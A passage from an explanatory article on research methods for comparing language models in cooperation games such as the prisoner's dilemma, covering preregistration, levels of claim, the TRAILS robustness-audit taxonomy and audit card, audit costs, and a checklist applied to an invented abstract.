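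An experimenter comparing two existing models can register the plan first and then draw new wordings, payoffs and partners for the main runs, since they can't wait for an unreleased model. For a claim about a class of models, such as reasoning models, testing the next few releases is a good option.

The plan should include:

- the main comparison and the exact formula for the score
- the models, settings, wordings, partners and number of runs
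- the rule for unreadable replies, and the failure rate at which a model drops out
- the statistical test and the family of tests it belongs to
- the smallest difference that matters, and the limits of the claim

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) asks for most of these and suggests registering in stages, so that researchers can still develop their prompts in a pilot.

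### Three levels of claim

| Level | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This configuration | "A cooperated more than B in this game with this prompt" | Enough runs of both models under equal settings |
| This family of tasks | "A cooperates more than B in repeated two-player dilemmas" | A sample of wordings, payoffs, partners and games, with their effects included in the interval |
| Models in general | "Reasoning models cooperate less" | All of the above, for several models from several developers, with each model or model family counted as one unit |

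The same data can support a narrow claim but not a broader one. In the budget example, 50 runs of one wording give strong evidence that A is ahead in that configuration, but almost no evidence about the family of tasks.

NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for ordinary benchmarks. Its paper *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy on a fixed set of questions separately from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

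### TRAILS and the audit card

In their May 2026 position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues argue that claims should be "no stronger than the robustness audits that support them". An audit involves repeating a simulation with other reasonable design choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Someone using a simulation to generate ideas should at least check that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. Claims about why something happens need broader checks, and policy advice needs the most extensive ones.

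TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) lists 13 things to vary. Five concern how the prompt presents a fixed setup, such as its format, wording and order of instructions. The other eight concern the setup itself, such as memory, group size and who can interact with whom. Researchers aren't expected to test all 13. The suggested approach is to start with choices that could plausibly produce the claimed effect, try several versions of each, and test several model families before writing about "LLM agents" in general.

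TRAILS leaves out some problems that matter for comparing models. It has no separate entry for payoff scale or leakage, and by design it excludes measurement, including the rule for unreadable replies. It is also meant for simulations of human behaviour, where the model is another design choice to vary. A comparison has to put every model through the same audit and test whether the difference between them holds.

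The Social Simulation Audit Card turns the list into a procedure. The researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test and marks each as relevant or irrelevant to it. A relevant change has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory, while an irrelevant one is just a technical choice. Before looking at any results, the researcher also registers what would count as preserving the claim. After the runs comes one of four verdicts:

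| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim held in every condition, and the tests were broad and precise enough |
| Scope-limited | It held only under some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | An irrelevant choice substantially changed the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests were too few or too imprecise |

For example, the claim that Grok contributes at least 5 units more than Claude in the collective-risk game would be classed as "implementation-sensitive", because it held under the original prompt and one rewording but failed under the other rewording.

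Ye and colleagues used the card on the claim that GPT-5.2 agents show stable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and reached the same verdict because persona format had a large effect. They were less clear about the memory format, which shifted cooperation by 6.2 points. They wrote that whether the claim still holds after that change depends on the tolerance, but they didn't give one, and the card only works if researchers do.

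An audit's results may not replicate either. The position paper also simulated 100 GPT-5.2 agents on a social network and measured how much they interacted with others who shared their views. Showing each agent 10 posts instead of 5 raised this measure from 0.247 to 0.277 (*p* = 0.014), while changing how often agents were active made no significant difference. In the later paper, the effect of more posts was only 0.001, and more frequent activity clearly raised the measure, by 0.068. By contrast, the persona effect in the prisoner's dilemma was nearly the same in both papers (76 and 75 points). The statistical tests differed and some details of the setup may have too, but small effects in an audit need repeating as much as small differences between models do.

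### What does an audit cost?

A full grid grows quickly as factors are added. *CoopEval* tested every combination of game, mechanism and models, which took more than 50,000 decisions even though each combination ran only three times. A small lab could reasonably object that it lacks the resources to add ten wordings and several payoff scales to such a grid.

A claim can cover more conditions without a full grid. In the ten-wording design, suppose payoffs also affect the models differently, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If all the runs use the same payoffs, the standard error for a claim about payoffs in general is 0.156. If each of a model's 50 runs uses newly drawn payoffs, and both models get the same draws, the standard error falls to 0.070 with no extra runs, hardly more than the 0.067 for wordings alone. But this design is bad at showing which payoffs caused a difference, so a surprising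 result needs a follow-up.

Messing's cost estimates also suggest that a moderate audit is enough. In his safety data, using three prompts and three judging models instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judging models and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%. These figures depend on how much his judging models disagreed, so a cooperation study needs its own pilot.

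### When an average is the wrong answer

A company that will use one particular prompt doesn't need the average over ten wordings. In the earlier table, A leads by 15 points on average but trails by 19 under wording 7, so B may be the better choice if that is the company's prompt. But with only five runs per model, run noise alone gives the 19-point difference a standard error of about 13 points. The company should run each model another 50 times with the company's prompt, and also test a few small edits, because somebody will probably change the prompt later.

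For readers who don't know which prompt they will use, the average across wordings is a reasonable summary, as long as the report also gives the result for each wording.

In principle, the card's distinction between relevant and irrelevant changes resolves another objection, that a sensible agent should respond to context, for example by cooperating more with friends. The claim only has to specify the relationship.

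Deciding what is relevant can be difficult, however. In the social network simulation, Ye and colleagues labelled the agents' activity level irrelevant, although people also differ in how often they post. A researcher who chose the label after seeing the results could change the finding from "implementation-sensitive" to the milder "scope-limited". Registering the labels in advance prevents this, and readers who disagree with a label can still draw their own conclusions.

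### A checklist for published comparisons

Here is an invented abstract:

> We compare five leading language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a prompt refined in pilot tests. Each model played 20 ten-round games with a copy of itself, giving 2,000 decisions across the five models. Model A cooperated 72% of the time, 15 percentage points more than Model B in second place (p < 0.001). We conclude that A is the most cooperative model and the safest choice for multi-agent systems.

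| Question | Applied to the abstract |
|---|---|
| What level of claim do the researchers make? | A general one about cooperation and safety, based on one configuration |
| Does the test separate ability from willingness? | No stated goal, comprehension check or ceiling |
| Are the model versions and settings exact and equal? | Not stated |
| Did the models face the same partners? | No, each played only its own copies |
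| Did the stakes or incentives vary? | Apparently not, so A may cooperate out of habit |
| Did the researchers test paraphrases? | No, they used one prompt |
| Did they vary payoff scale, labels and option order? | Not stated |
| Could the models know the game? | Certainly, and there is no altered version |
| What is the unit of analysis? | Apparently the decision, but it should be the game |
| Did they correct for multiple comparisons? | Not stated, and five models make ten pairs |
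| Did they fix the analysis in advance? | Not stated, and they may have tuned the prompt to get this result |
| How stable is the ranking? | Unknown |
| How did they treat unreadable replies? | Not stated |

Some missing answers may be in the full paper, so a reader should look there before dismissing the result. The statistics are easy to check roughly. Each model made 400 decisions, and treating them as independent does give *p* < 0.001. But each model played only 20 games. If we treat games as independent instead, and they vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two models is 6.3 points and *p* is about 0.02. This is above the 0.005 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs.

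For a claim about other wordings, we can use the standard deviations from the budget example. With one wording and 20 runs, the standard error is 0.181, so the interval runs from roughly −20 to +50 points.

The word "safest" has no support at all. A model that cooperates with its own copies may let other agents exploit it.

On these assumptions, the researchers could fairly write: "In 20 games of self-play with one prompt, Model A cooperated 72% of the time and Model B 57%. The difference was 15 points (95% interval 2 to 28, not corrected for multiple comparisons). We did not test other prompts, partners or games."
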